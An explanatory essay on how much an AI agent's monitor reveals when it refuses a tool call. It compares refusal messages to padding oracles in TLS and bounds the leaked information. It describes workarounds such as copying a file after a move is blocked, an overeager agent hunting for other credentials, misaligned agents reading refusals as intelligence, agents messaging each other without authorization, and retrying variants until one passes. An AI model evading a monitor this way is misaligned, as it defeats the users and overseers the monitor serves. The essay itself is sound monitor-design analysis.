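# Does explaining refusals to an AI agent teach it to evade its monitor?

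## What happens when an AI agent's action is refused

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a file manager or an email program, reading the results and choosing the next call. The host is the software that runs the agent, passes on its calls and returns the results. A tool call can delete a database or send a confidential file to a stranger, so many hosts check calls before carrying them out. The monitor is whatever does the checking, which may be a fixed rule, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into harmless and dangerous), another language model or a person. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent usually receives a message and carries on with its task. "Refusal" covers both the monitor's decision and that message.

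A monitor's designer has to decide how much a refusal message should explain. If the message identifies the rule that blocked the action, the agent can correct a mistake or ask the user for permission. But the message also reveals something about the rule's limits, which could help the agent, or someone steering it, reach the forbidden result another way.

The refusals discussed here come from something outside the model, such as a monitor, and the model usually keeps working after one. "Refusal" can also mean that a model declines a user's request. *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from the AI company Anthropic, lists "refusal" in this second sense as one of the signals on which the host leaves the loop of tool calls. A monitor's refusal normally leaves that loop running.

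### One refused action, step by step

*From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that could arise in many offices. A user asks an agent to put a customer list in a folder. An outside vendor collects the folder's contents every night, and company policy forbids putting customer data there.

The host first sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model answers with a structured request that names a tool (here, one that moves files) and gives its arguments (the list and the vendor's folder). As Anthropic puts it, the model "never runs anything on its own", so the file does not move until other software carries out the model's request.

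Next, the monitor examines the proposed call. In the office example, a fixed rule is enough because it only has to recognize a move into the vendor's folder. If a person decides, the wait can be long. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to building agents with the company's software, describes a scheme in which the host records an interruption instead of executing the call. Once someone has approved or rejected the action, the same run resumes from its saved state.

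After a refusal, the host does not run the tool call and returns a message to the agent. Lian and colleagues read the source code of three hosts, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that all three return the refusal as the result of the tool call, in the same form as an ordinary error. Gemini CLI has an internal label for policy violations but does not pass it to the model. The agent can therefore tell a refusal from an error only by the wording of the message. Some interfaces let the host flag a failed call. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, for example, describes an optional error marker for tool results. That marker applies to failures in general, so it does not by itself distinguish a policy decision from a broken network connection.

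The host then adds the message to the conversation and calls the model again. The agent may repeat the call, try another tool, change its plan to fit the rule, ask the user or give up. *ReAct* (2022) gave an early description of this cycle of acting and observing, interleaved with the model's written reasoning. In ReAct, a thought doesn't affect the outside world, so it returns no observation. A refused action also leaves the outside world unchanged, but it does return an observation, from which the agent can learn how the monitor responds to that action.

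Refusals are common in tightly restricted settings. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, recorded at least one blocked action in 675 of 2,051 trials under its strict security configuration. Trials in which the agent hit the ban on outgoing network traffic averaged 10.5 denials, compared with 1.4 for trials in which it lacked the necessary privileges. The evaluation attributes the high number of network denials mostly to persistence, though some of the repeated attempts may not be deliberate, since ordinary software often retries failed connections automatically. Agents gave up more readily in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents. In all 15 runs where an enforced barrier refused access to an address, the agent stopped and reported the refusal. In a separate task, one agent sent seven denied requests before reporting that it needed confirmation.

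### Four levels of feedback

The message can carry more or less information. In the case of the customer list, the levels look roughly like this:

| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Silence | An empty result, or one that looks normal, although the file has not moved |
| Bare refusal | The host did not move the file |
| Reason | The host did not move the file, because company policy forbids customer data in the vendor's folder |
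| Reason with recovery hint | The same, followed by advice on how to continue the task |

A silent refusal reveals the least, but it can leave the agent unaware that anything went wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injected failures into the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. The agents recognized that something was wrong in 91.3% of trials when a tool announced an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a correctly formatted but false value. They also reported nonexistent problems in 26.8% of trials, so even the 58.8% somewhat overstates their ability to detect failures. These were technical failures with no monitor involved, but they suggest that an agent that doesn't know its action was refused might well tell the user that the vendor can pick up the list tonight.

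An agent that receives a bare refusal knows that the file did not move, but not whether the cause was a full disk or a company policy. Even if it infers that a rule was involved, it cannot tell whether the rule concerns the folder, the customer data or moving files in general. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a study of rule-checking for agents, found that agents often repeated the same call when they got no further feedback. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) examined agents whose search tool refuses to answer and found that the wording of the refusal affected whether the agents themselves held back from answering.

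A host can give the reason for a refusal, the part of the message that identifies the rule or concern, to the person in charge and keep it from the agent. Anthropic offers this choice to users who attach their own checks to its coding agent, Claude Code. When a check that relies on a language model blocks a tool call, the agent's turn ends by default and the user sees the reason as a warning. With a different setting, the agent receives the reason and continues.

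A recovery hint is advice on how to proceed after an action fails or is refused. Tool developers write these hints mainly for technical failures, where suggesting another tool is helpful. After a refusal, a hint is useful if it helps the agent comply with the rule, for example by suggesting that it ask the owner of the customer data for approval. A hint to try a different file tool may lead the agent to bypass the rule, even if the developer meant it only for disk faults.

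### Workarounds and safe recoveries

Lian and colleagues distinguish effects from paths to define when a second attempt is wrong. An effect is a change that the policy governs. In this case, the effect is that the vendor can read the customer list. A path is a tool call that produces the effect. Moving the file is one path, and copying it into the folder is another. Company policies concern effects, but the rules that enforce them often cover particular paths, so a rule about moving files doesn't stop the agent from copying them.

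A workaround reaches the forbidden result by a path the monitor did not block. A safe recovery finishes the task, or part of it, in a way the rules permit. If the policy allows it, the agent might prepare a version of the list with no personal details, or obtain the missing approval. The agents in *LEANGUARD* sometimes recovered by looking up the user or obtaining confirmation, and then issuing the blocked call again. An agent can therefore properly repeat a blocked call once the circumstances have changed, and it can also attempt a workaround with a call that looks quite different.

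Now suppose that no policy forbids the move, but it fails because the storage system is briefly unavailable. This is a fault, a technical failure of a permitted action. Copying the file is now the right thing to do, since it does what the user asked for and the host allows. After a refusal, the same copying call with the same arguments would put customer data where the company does not want it. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing why the first call failed.

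Lian and colleagues turn this into a formal requirement. Let *D*ₜ contain every effect the host has refused by step *t* of a session. No call that the host executes after step *t* should produce an effect in *D*ₜ by any path. A fault adds nothing to *D*ₜ, so the agent can still look for another path after one. A monitor that checks each call separately meets the requirement only for the paths its rules cover.

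Persistence is usually useful in an agent. According to *Handle tool calls*, Anthropic's model Claude will retry an invalid request two or three times with corrections before it apologizes to the user. A monitor's refusal calls for a different response. Under the rules in *Auto-review*, OpenAI's manual for a monitor in its coding agent Codex, a refused agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. It may continue only with a "materially safer alternative"; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. If the review merely times out, the host sends the agent a message saying that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

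*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative picture of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The monitor reviewed 720 of them and refused seven. In four cases the agent continued by a safer route, and in the other three it stopped to ask the user. This gives some indication of how often each response occurs, but seven cases are very few, and Trębacz and colleagues do not explain how they told a safer route from a workaround.

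### When the monitor is wrong

A false positive is a harmless action that the monitor blocks. For example, the customer list might contain only invented names that the vendor needs to test a program. The monitor would still block the action because it involves a customer list and a forbidden folder.

Designers can reduce such errors, but usually only by letting more dangerous actions through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage monitor, which the company tested on 10,000 of its employees' real tool calls. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding a second, more careful stage cut that to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions the monitor allowed rose from 6.6% to 17%, measured on only 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Even at 0.4%, an agent that makes 250 harmless calls will have one refused by mistake, on average.

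Hosts let agents continue after a refusal in large part because long tasks would seldom finish if each false positive ended the session. Anthropic reports that an agent usually responds to a false positive by reconsidering and finding another path, which takes a single retry. But the agent is poorly placed to judge whether the monitor has made a mistake. An agent that copies the test list into the folder because it considers the refusal silly is doing just what it would do with the real list. Asking someone with the authority to overrule the monitor is slower, but it does not depend on the agent being right.

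### Why the agent proposed the action

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might attempt something dangerous, and a stated reason is likely to work differently in each case.

An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve of. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching for other credentials without asking anyone. Trębacz and colleagues think developers encourage such behavior by optimizing the main agent to complete tasks, which inclines it to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. Giving this agent the reason for a refusal may remind it of the user's wishes, or may only describe the obstacle more precisely.

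The mistaken agent has misjudged the consequences. It might think the vendor's folder is an internal one. An explanation has the clearest benefit here, because it supplies a fact the agent lacks.

An attacker can also steer the agent by planting instructions in a file, web page or tool result that the agent reads. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent may then serve the attacker's purpose without any goal of its own, and the attacker may gain access to whatever the monitor explains to the agent.

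Finally, a misaligned agent pursues a goal that neither the user nor the developer gave it, so it treats the reason for a refusal as information about an opponent. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see such agents in practice. That assessment is already out of date. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has since examined a July 2026 misalignment incident in which agents at OpenAI passed messages to one another without authorization.

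The monitor often cannot tell these agents apart, because the proposed call to move the customer list is the same in all four cases. Most systems also give the same reply in each case.

### Three meanings of "teach"

The claim that refusals "teach" an agent to evade its monitor can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning doesn't support the others.

In the weakest sense of "teach", the agent uses the refusal message within the same session. Each time the host calls the model, it sends the earlier conversation, including any refusals. An agent that has read about the rule on customer data can therefore consider it at every later step, whether to follow it or to get around it. The model itself does not change, so the knowledge is lost when the session ends and the host discards the conversation.

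A lasting change requires training, in which developers adjust the model's internal parameters, and they can use records of past runs to do this. Anthropic states that it optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools, and that Claude recovers from errors more gracefully with those tools as a result. Developers want that recovery after a fault. But if the training runs also contained refusals, and a run counted as successful because the agent found a way past one, the same process could in principle strengthen a habit of evasion. The model would then carry the habit into sessions where it had never seen the monitor's explanations.

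Information about refusals can also outlast a session without any training. An agent may save notes for later use, and hosts often keep transcripts. OpenAI's Codex, for example, stores the records of its review sessions on the user's computer by default. A later agent that reads such notes or records learns what the monitor blocked before. An outsider who can submit requests through the agent and see how the monitor responds can learn this too, and can compare many refusals even if no agent remembers them. Attackers on encrypted systems used a similar method with "padding oracles", servers whose error responses revealed the contents of secret messages.

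## How error messages gave away encrypted data

Block ciphers, a common kind of encryption, work on blocks of fixed length, often 16 bytes. (A byte is a unit of data with 256 possible values.) Few messages fill their last block exactly, so the sender adds filler, called padding, which the receiver removes after decrypting. To show where the message ends, one widely used scheme fills *n* missing bytes with the number *n*. One missing byte becomes 1, and three become 3, 3, 3. If a decrypted message ends in 7, 2, 3, the padding is invalid, which means something went wrong in transit.

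A server would naturally report an error in that case, but the error also reveals the answer to a yes/no question about the decrypted data, which nobody outside the connection should be able to see. This makes the server an oracle, a system whose responses to repeated queries let someone work out what it should keep secret. One response is almost useless, but an attacker who has intercepted an encrypted message can send the server thousands of altered versions and note which ones it rejects for bad padding.

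### From one bit to the whole message

*Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) described the first well-known attack of this kind. It applied to SSL 3.0, the forerunner of TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that protects most web traffic. At the start of a connection, the client chose a random secret, padded it into a block, encrypted the block with the server's public RSA key and sent it. The block had to begin with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by at least eight nonzero bytes of padding and a zero byte to mark the padding's end. If the decrypted block broke this format, the server sent an alert and closed the connection.

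RSA treats the block as one very large number. An attacker can multiply this hidden number by a chosen factor without decrypting it, and if the server accepts the result, the attacker learns that the product begins with the right two bytes. Each acceptance narrows the range in which the original number can lie, until only one value remains. Bleichenbacher estimated that roughly one altered message in 360,000 passes the check by chance, so finding the first few acceptances takes nearly all of the 2²⁰ queries (about a million) that the attack needs with a typical key. After that, the attacker can choose factors that are much more likely to produce an accepted message, and halving the remaining range takes only about eleven queries.

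Bleichenbacher tested the attack on a simulated oracle, where it took between 300,000 and 2 million queries. The cryptographer Hal Finney also examined how three real SSL servers responded to errors. One checked only the format. Another made further checks but sent different alerts for different failures, so the attack still worked. Only the third revealed nothing through its alerts.

Bleichenbacher also considered a sender who signs each message so that the receiver can detect forgeries. An attacker cannot forge the signature but can still learn whether the format was correct if the error message specifies which of the two was wrong. If the error messages are identical but the server checks the signature only after the format has passed, the attacker can learn this from the response time. Bleichenbacher concluded that "even sending out error messages can present a security risk".

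Four years later Vaudenay, in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding*, found a much cheaper attack on block ciphers. Many systems used them in a mode called CBC (cipher block chaining), which mixes each block with the encrypted block before it. The receiver recovers block *i* of the message as

*P*ᵢ = *D*(*C*ᵢ) ⊕ *C*ᵢ₋₁

where *C*ᵢ is the encrypted block, *D* is decryption with the secret key and ⊕ combines two bytes bit by bit. The attacker cannot compute *D* but can alter *C*ᵢ₋₁, which changes any chosen byte of the decrypted block by a known amount. The server's verdict on the padding can then settle one byte at a time.

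The oracle greatly reduces the number of guesses an attacker needs. A byte has 256 possible values, so 256 yes/no answers are enough to determine one, and a 16-byte block takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096, apart from an occasional extra query to rule out a coincidence. The average is about half that. Someone who has to guess the whole block at once faces 256¹⁶ = 2¹²⁸ possibilities, a number with 39 digits. In general, a block of *b* bytes with *W* possible values each takes about *bW*/2 queries with the oracle, against *W*ᵇ possibilities without it. For the eight-byte blocks in Vaudenay's example, that is 1,024 queries per block. The attacker does this without learning the key or breaking the cipher.

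The damage depended on how a system responded to an error. WTLS, a version of the protocol for mobile phones, sent its error warnings unencrypted and usually kept the session open, because setting up a new one took a lot of computation for a phone. Vaudenay considered it a perfect oracle. TLS itself ended the session at the first padding error, which Vaudenay compared to a bomb that either gives an answer or explodes. An attacker who gets only one wrong guess has to guess several bytes together instead of one at a time, which multiplies the possibilities. The chance of getting two bytes right is 1 in 65,536.

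A third protocol, IPsec, discarded invalid messages without replying and logged the error. Vaudenay thought even this could leak information, since an attacker might infer that a message was invalid from the receiver's inactivity or from the behavior of whoever read the log.

### Repairs that hid the answer

The first version of TLS had separate alerts for bad padding and for a bad message authentication code (MAC), a short tag, computed with a secret key, that lets the receiver detect tampering. The sender computed the MAC first and then added the padding, so the receiver had to remove the padding before it could check the MAC. An easy fix was to use the same alert for both errors, as SSL 3.0 already did, but Vaudenay doubted that this was enough to make them indistinguishable.

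In 2003 Canvel and colleagues showed that the doubt was justified. They attacked OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of TLS, by measuring how quickly it reported errors. As AlFardan and Paterson recount in *Lucky Thirteen*, OpenSSL skipped the MAC check when the padding was wrong, so it reported padding errors sooner than MAC errors. Canvel and colleagues also found a way around TLS closing the session after an error. If a program reconnects automatically and sends the same password in the same position each time, the attacker can make one query per session and combine the results.

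In the next version of the standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.1*, Dierks and Rescorla (2006) advised implementers to use the same alert for both errors. They also required servers to take essentially the same time over good and bad padding, and recommended computing the MAC in either case. They acknowledged that a small timing difference remained, but it was "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable". Some code still used the old alert in October 2019, when Caswell replaced it in *OpenSSL_1_1_1-stable update* because it could give an attacker too much information.

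AlFardan and Paterson showed in 2013 that attackers could exploit the remaining difference. Their attack, Lucky Thirteen, is named after the 13 bytes of header data included in the MAC calculation. With certain message lengths, some kinds of valid padding shorten that calculation by one step, or a few hundred clock cycles on a modern processor. Network delays are far larger and vary from message to message, but they average out over many measurements. An attacker on the same local network needed about 2²³ sessions (8.4 million) to recover a block reliably. If the hidden text used a restricted alphabet, as web cookies often do, 2¹⁹ sessions (about 524,000) were enough.

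Every implementation that AlFardan and Paterson examined was vulnerable to the attack or a variant of it. Another group had independently noticed the same timing difference but dismissed it as too small to measure over a network. A 2011 proof that Paterson coauthored had shown that the construction was secure, but only if an attacker could not tell why decryption had failed.

AlFardan and Paterson thought the attack posed little danger to ordinary TLS users, because an attacker had to be close to the target and generate a very large number of sessions. They considered it fully practical against DTLS, a related protocol in which a session can continue after an error. They also rejected adding random delays to the server's responses, since an attacker can average those out too.

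OpenSSL's fix for Lucky Thirteen then introduced another padding oracle. *Curious padding oracle in OpenSSL* (2016) explains that a faulty check of the decrypted message created a direct oracle, which an attacker could use without timing anything. Many reports wrongly described it as a timing problem.

### Removing the oracle

All these repairs tried to hide the result of the padding check, but the server still ran that check on messages an attacker could have altered. In 2002, Vaudenay had proposed checking a message's authenticity before looking at its padding. The same year, John Black and Hector Urtubia recommended authenticated encryption, which combines secrecy with a check for tampering. Their paper came up in a 2003 mailing-list discussion of the *OpenSSL Security Advisory* on timing attacks. TLS kept checking the padding first for years. It "famously did it the wrong way round",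 Adam Langley wrote in *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013), a post on the blog ImperialViolet.

Gutmann (2014), in *Encrypt-then-MAC for Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS)*, specified a way to reverse the order of encryption and MAC computation. The sender encrypts the data and then computes the MAC over the result. The receiver checks the MAC first and, if it is wrong, stops without decrypting anything. In one implementation, changing the order took fewer than a dozen lines of code, plus about 50 to let the two sides agree to use the new order.

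An altered message now fails in the same way regardless of its padding. The server can say that the MAC was wrong, because the attacker already knows that the message is a forgery. By contrast, to hide whether the padding was good, the server must respond identically in every observable way, including the alert, the timing and whatever it does next. Those responses must also stay identical through every later change to the code, such as the repair for Lucky Thirteen.

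*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2018) dropped the vulnerable constructions. It permits only authenticated encryption and no longer uses the RSA key exchange that Bleichenbacher attacked. The current edition, *RFC 9846* (2026) from the internet standards body IETF, keeps both changes.

As an additional defense, TLS 1.3 servers still conceal which decryption error occurred. They send the same alert for all of them and close the connection, and the next connection uses fresh keys. But Rescorla warns that an attacker may be able to impersonate a server, even in TLS 1.3 connections, if it also accepts earlier versions of TLS with the old RSA key exchange. Researchers found variants of Bleichenbacher's oracle in many servers in 2018 and again in 2023.

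TLS 1.3 can also leak information in ways unrelated to padding. Some clients identify themselves by naming a key they already share with the server. If a client names a real key but can't prove it has that key, the server ends the connection. If the client names a key that doesn't exist, the server may ignore the name and continue with an ordinary certificate, so an attacker can learn which names are real from how the server responds.

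### The same conditions in an agent's monitor

The attacks on padding relied on four conditions:

- a secret that stayed the same while the attacker worked on it
- answers that were reliable, or became so with repetition
- many cheap queries
- a problem that split into small steps, each of which the server confirmed separately

A monitor's rules may stay the same for months, much longer than the keys of a TLS session, but they often aren't secret. In the customer list example, the company presumably tells its staff not to share customer data and could put the same policy in the agent's instructions. The agent would then learn nothing new from a refusal that cites the policy.

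The gap between the policy and its enforcement is more likely to be secret. For instance, the monitor's rule might cover moving a file but not copying it. Whether a reason exposes the gap depends on its wording. "Company policy forbids customer data in this folder" describes the policy, while "the move command is blocked for this folder" describes the mechanism and suggests trying another command. If the monitor is a classifier, even its developers may be unable to say exactly which actions it will block, so an outsider has to find out by testing it.

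Unlike the content of an encrypted message, a monitor's rule is usually harmless in itself, and knowing it only helps someone who can also find a gap. If the host blocks the agent's access to the vendor's folder through every tool, the host can explain the refusal in full, much as a server that checks the MAC first can openly report a bad MAC. Blocking every route to the folder is the closest equivalent to removing the oracle, and it meets Lian and colleagues' requirement that no path should lead to a refused effect.

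Like the uniform TLS alert, a bare refusal reveals that something was rejected but not why. A server can treat all bad messages alike because its honest clients don't need the details. But an agent needs to know whether its action succeeded before it can choose the next one. Even if the host falsely reported success, the agent could look in the folder and see that the list wasn't there.

A fixed rule gives the same verdict every time. A classifier or language model may judge two descriptions of the same action differently, and its verdict may also depend on the earlier conversation. This makes it harder to learn what the monitor blocks, but Lucky Thirteen suggests that random variation mostly increases the number of queries an attacker needs.

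Inconsistency can also help an agent that learns nothing from its refusals. Someone decrypting a message needs hundreds or thousands of correct answers, but an agent seeking a forbidden result needs only one mistaken approval. In the small test described earlier, Anthropic's two-stage monitor allowed 17% of dangerous actions. If an agent tried five variants of such an action, each with an independent 17% chance of approval, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%. The real figure is probably lower, because a monitor that recognizes the first variant is likely to recognize the others. But to the extent that an agent can succeed just by retrying, withholding the reasons for refusals doesn't prevent it.

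An ordinary agent differs most from the attackers on TLS in how many queries it can easily make. Vaudenay's attack takes about a thousand queries for even a short block, and Bleichenbacher's takes about a million. The network ban in *Permission Denied* led to only about ten denials per trial. Each new attempt by an agent usually requires another call to the model, and the host can log the attempts and limit their number.

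Such a limit works against a determined outsider only if it covers everyone probing the same rule. TLS ended the session after one error, yet attackers could still recover a password that a program resent in every new session. Similarly, someone with many accounts could test a monitor a few times from each. Someone with a copy of the monitor could test it privately, without the company logging any of the attempts.

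Queries to a monitor can also do harm directly, because the host carries out the actions the monitor approves. When a TLS server accepted an altered message, the attacker gained only information. An outsider can test a monitor with invented customer data, but an agent in the middle of its task will usually be trying to move the real customer list.

Detailed reasons come closest to a padding oracle when an action has to pass several independent checks. Suppose an attacker has ten options each for the file, the destination and the tool, and only one combination will pass. If refusals give no reason, the attacker may have to try all 1,000 combinations. If each refusal names a failed check, the attacker can work out the three choices separately in at most 30 attempts. TLS's two alerts had a similar effect because they distinguished padding errors from MAC errors.

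Many monitors' checks can't be separated so neatly. A language model may judge the whole action at once, so changing the destination can change how it judges the data. In other cases, the agent has too few options to try for separating the checks to matter. If a rule blocks moving but not copying, the agent may find the gap on its second attempt, with or without an explanation.

Cryptographers also assume an attacker who wants the secret, whereas an agent may not be trying to evade anything. If it was only mistaken, it may comply once it knows the reason for the refusal. A vague alert does little harm to honest TLS users because their software almost never sends bad padding, but honest agents do get refused, sometimes by mistake, and a vague message can leave them unable to finish legitimate work.

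The comparison therefore fits best when an outsider uses many accounts to probe an unpublished classifier that reports which of its checks failed. That attacker has a fixed target, can make many queries, and can divide the problem into parts. The comparison fits poorly when a single agent meets a published rule a few times in one session, because the rule is already known and a handful of refusals is far too few for the kind of search that broke TLS. The remaining possibility is that the agent will read the explanation and see an obvious alternative, which requires no oracle.

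## How much information a refusal can carry

An agent needs almost no information from its monitor if it already knows an obvious alternative to the refused action. Otherwise, it has to learn from the monitor's answers, and a simple count gives an upper limit on how much those answers can reveal.

### Counting the possible records

Suppose an agent, or someone steering it, proposes *n* actions in turn, and the monitor approves or refuses each one. Any two who follow the same plan and receive the same sequence of answers learn the same things about the monitor, so the number of possible sequences limits how much the answers can reveal. If there are *N* possible sequences, the answers carry at most log₂ *N* bits of information, so a single yes/no answer carries at most one bit.

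Now let the host end the session after *d* refusals, and let each refusal give one of *r* possible reasons. If the monitor refuses exactly *i* attempts, those refusals can fall among the *n* attempts in C(*n*, *i*) ways, and their reasons can vary in *r*ⁱ ways. The number of possible records is therefore at most

*N* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *r*ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *i* = *d*

Three attempts with at most one bare refusal can produce four possible records, or two bits, because the refusal may come first, second, third or not at all. If the refusal can give either of two reasons, there are seven possible records, or 2.8 bits.

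For 100 attempts, the limits are:

| Refusals allowed | Bare refusals | 20 possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 bits | 30 bits |
| 20 | 69 bits | 155 bits |
| No cap | 100 bits | 439 bits |

A cap of 20 refusals is realistic, since Claude Code's auto mode uses one. At that cap, adding reasons more than doubles the maximum information the refusals can reveal. Lowering the cap has an even larger effect, since three refusals with reasons can reveal less than half as much as 20 without them. A host that wants to reveal less could keep its explanations and stop the agent sooner, although false positives would end more legitimate sessions.

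### What the limit leaves out

The count assumes a fixed list of reasons. If the monitor writes free text instead, a 55-byte message has 2⁴⁴⁰ possible values, about as many as the entire uncapped record has with reason codes. Most of those values are gibberish, and a monitor that picks from 20 prepared sentences reveals no more than one that picks from 20 codes. But a language model that composes its own refusals might mention a detail of its instructions that no code would have covered.

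Response times can reveal more. If a searcher can distinguish four different delays, each answer carries up to two extra bits, or up to 200 bits over 100 attempts. A cap on refusals doesn't prevent this, because the timing of approvals can also reveal information. For example, if a slow second stage examines only the actions that a fast first stage has flagged, a delayed approval shows that the first stage flagged the action.

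A searcher can also learn much less from an answer than the limit allows. The padding attack needed up to 4,096 yes/no answers to recover a 128-bit block. Verdicts on an agent's actions can be even less informative. In the earlier example, only one of 1,000 combinations of file, destination and tool passes, so the first attempt will almost certainly fail, and a bare verdict on it carries about 0.011 bits on average. If the monitor checks the file, the destination and the tool in that order and names the first one that fails, the average rises to about 0.52 bits. This only doubles the theoretical limit per answer, from one bit to two, but the searcher learns about 45 times as much on average.

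But a few bits can be enough. Picking one combination out of 1,000 takes only ten bits, so a limit of 69 bits doesn't rule it out. A refusal that gives the move command as the reason, chosen from a list of 20, carries at most 4.3 bits, but a model that knows how to copy files needs no more than that to try copying instead. Chinaei (2026) also notes in *Causality Laundering* that a refusal can itself disclose a fact about the protected item, such as that it exists.

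### Theorems about restricted feedback

Statisticians face a related problem when they test predictive models. An analyst usually sets aside part of the data, called the holdout, to check how well a model works on examples it hasn't seen. If the analyst keeps adjusting the model based on the results, it starts to fit chance patterns in the holdout, and its score rises without its predictions on new data getting any better.

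Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated examples with 10,000 random attributes and assigned the labels at random, so no model could be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst used the holdout to help select 500 attributes and then again to test the finished model, which scored over 63%.

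A monitor can fail in the same way, because a searcher who sees enough verdicts may find an unsafe action that passes. Dwork and colleagues address this by limiting the number of possible records. Suppose that without feedback, each attempt has at most a probability β of fooling the check. A searcher with a fixed plan has one next attempt for each possible record, so with *N* possible records, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is at most *N* · β. One of their algorithms, SparseValidate, answers yes/no questions about the holdout until a set number have failed, and they count its possible records in the same way as above.

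This protection can be very strong. With a holdout of 20,000 examples, the chance that a given model's score is off by more than five percentage points is at most about 1 in 2¹⁴³. Even after 69 bits of feedback, the chance is at most about 1 in 2⁷⁴.

Monitors seldom have such a margin. Anthropic's two-stage monitor allowed 17% of dangerous actions in a small test. If we treat that as the chance of success without feedback, the bound exceeds 100% with only six possible records and so guarantees nothing. Three bare verdicts have eight possible records. The comparison is loose because a monitor's blind spots aren't a random sample, as a holdout is, but it shows that restricting feedback can do little to protect a check that is already easy to fool.

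Dwork and colleagues' other algorithm, Thresholdout, confirms a result when the training data and the holdout roughly agree. When they disagree, it gives a deliberately blurred value and deducts one from a budget. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them draw on the budget. Similarly, if nearly all of an agent's actions are approved, the host can let it make many calls and ration only the refusals.

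*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applied this idea to machine learning competitions, in which participants submit predictions repeatedly and see a score each time. The competition platform Kaggle gave scores to five decimal places. The paper's algorithm shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. Scores run from 0 to 1, so with a margin of 0.1 a participant can see only about ten improvements. By the paper's formula, 100 submissions reveal at most 144 bits, and 1,000 submissions at most 183. With five-decimal scores, the same numbers of submissions could reveal about 1,660 and 16,600 bits.

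The worst-case error of Kaggle's method grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 submissions from a real competition with the Ladder and the ranking hardly changed, so ordinary participants lose little.

A numerical risk rating attached to each refusal is the closest thing a monitor has to a five-decimal score. An agent searching for a way past the monitor could make small changes to an action and see whether the rating fell, even while the monitor refused every version. A monitor can withhold the rating and still name the policy that applies.

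The Ladder's simplest version tracks each team's best score separately and assumes that nobody holds more than one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Similarly, if refusals are capped per account, the total number an agent can receive grows in proportion to the number of accounts it holds.

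### Explanations that give away a model

Some explanations reveal much more than the decisions they explain. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies a common way of explaining image classifiers, which shows how strongly each pixel influenced the result. Such an explanation is a gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each part of the input would change the model's output.

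The simplest model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results,

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₐ*x*ₐ

where *a* is the number of inputs. Its gradient is just the list of weights, so one explanation reveals the entire model. Milli and colleagues compared this with learning from predictions alone, using a slightly more complex one-layer model for images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels. Identifying the model took one query with a gradient, compared with 784 queries without.

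They also proved that, for networks with two layers, the number of queries needed with gradients depends on the number of hidden units but not on the number of inputs. Without gradients, it grows with both. The proof assumes that the searcher can choose the inputs freely and receives exact outputs and gradients. It also assumes that the hidden units respond to the input in sufficiently different ways (their weights must be linearly independent).

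In experiments, gradients gave less of an advantage as models became more complex. A copy of a small image network reached 95% accuracy with ten gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold, and they helped very little when the researchers tried to copy one of these networks using the other's architecture. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do to make them easier to read, gave almost no protection against copying.

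A sentence such as "company policy forbids customer data in this folder" carries far less information than 784 numbers. The result applies more directly to a monitor that reports how much each word or argument contributed to its decision, which could help an outsider build a copy of the monitor. Current monitors are also often large language models, which are far more complex than the models Milli and colleagues tried to copy.

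### When secrecy harms the decision-maker

These results measure what a searcher gains from feedback. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory, studies people who adapt to a decision rule, such as loan applicants who open another credit card to improve their chances of approval. Some of its results show what the decision-maker can lose by hiding the rule.

Most early work assumed that applicants knew the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considers a bank that hides its rule, so applicants have to infer it from other people's outcomes. The bank still uses a rule designed for applicants who know it, hoping that applicants' guesses will be close enough.

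A small error in those guesses can do a lot of damage. Suppose that people with a true score of at least 50 are creditworthy, and anyone can raise their score by up to ten points with acceptable effort. The bank therefore sets the bar at 60, which every creditworthy applicant can reach. If the bank hides the bar and applicants think it is 58, those who start below 58 will raise their scores only to 58, and those who start at 58 or 59 won't change anything. The bank then rejects every creditworthy applicant with a true score below 60. If applicants think the bar is 62, the bank rejects only the creditworthy applicants with true scores below 52, who don't try because they think they can't reach the bar.

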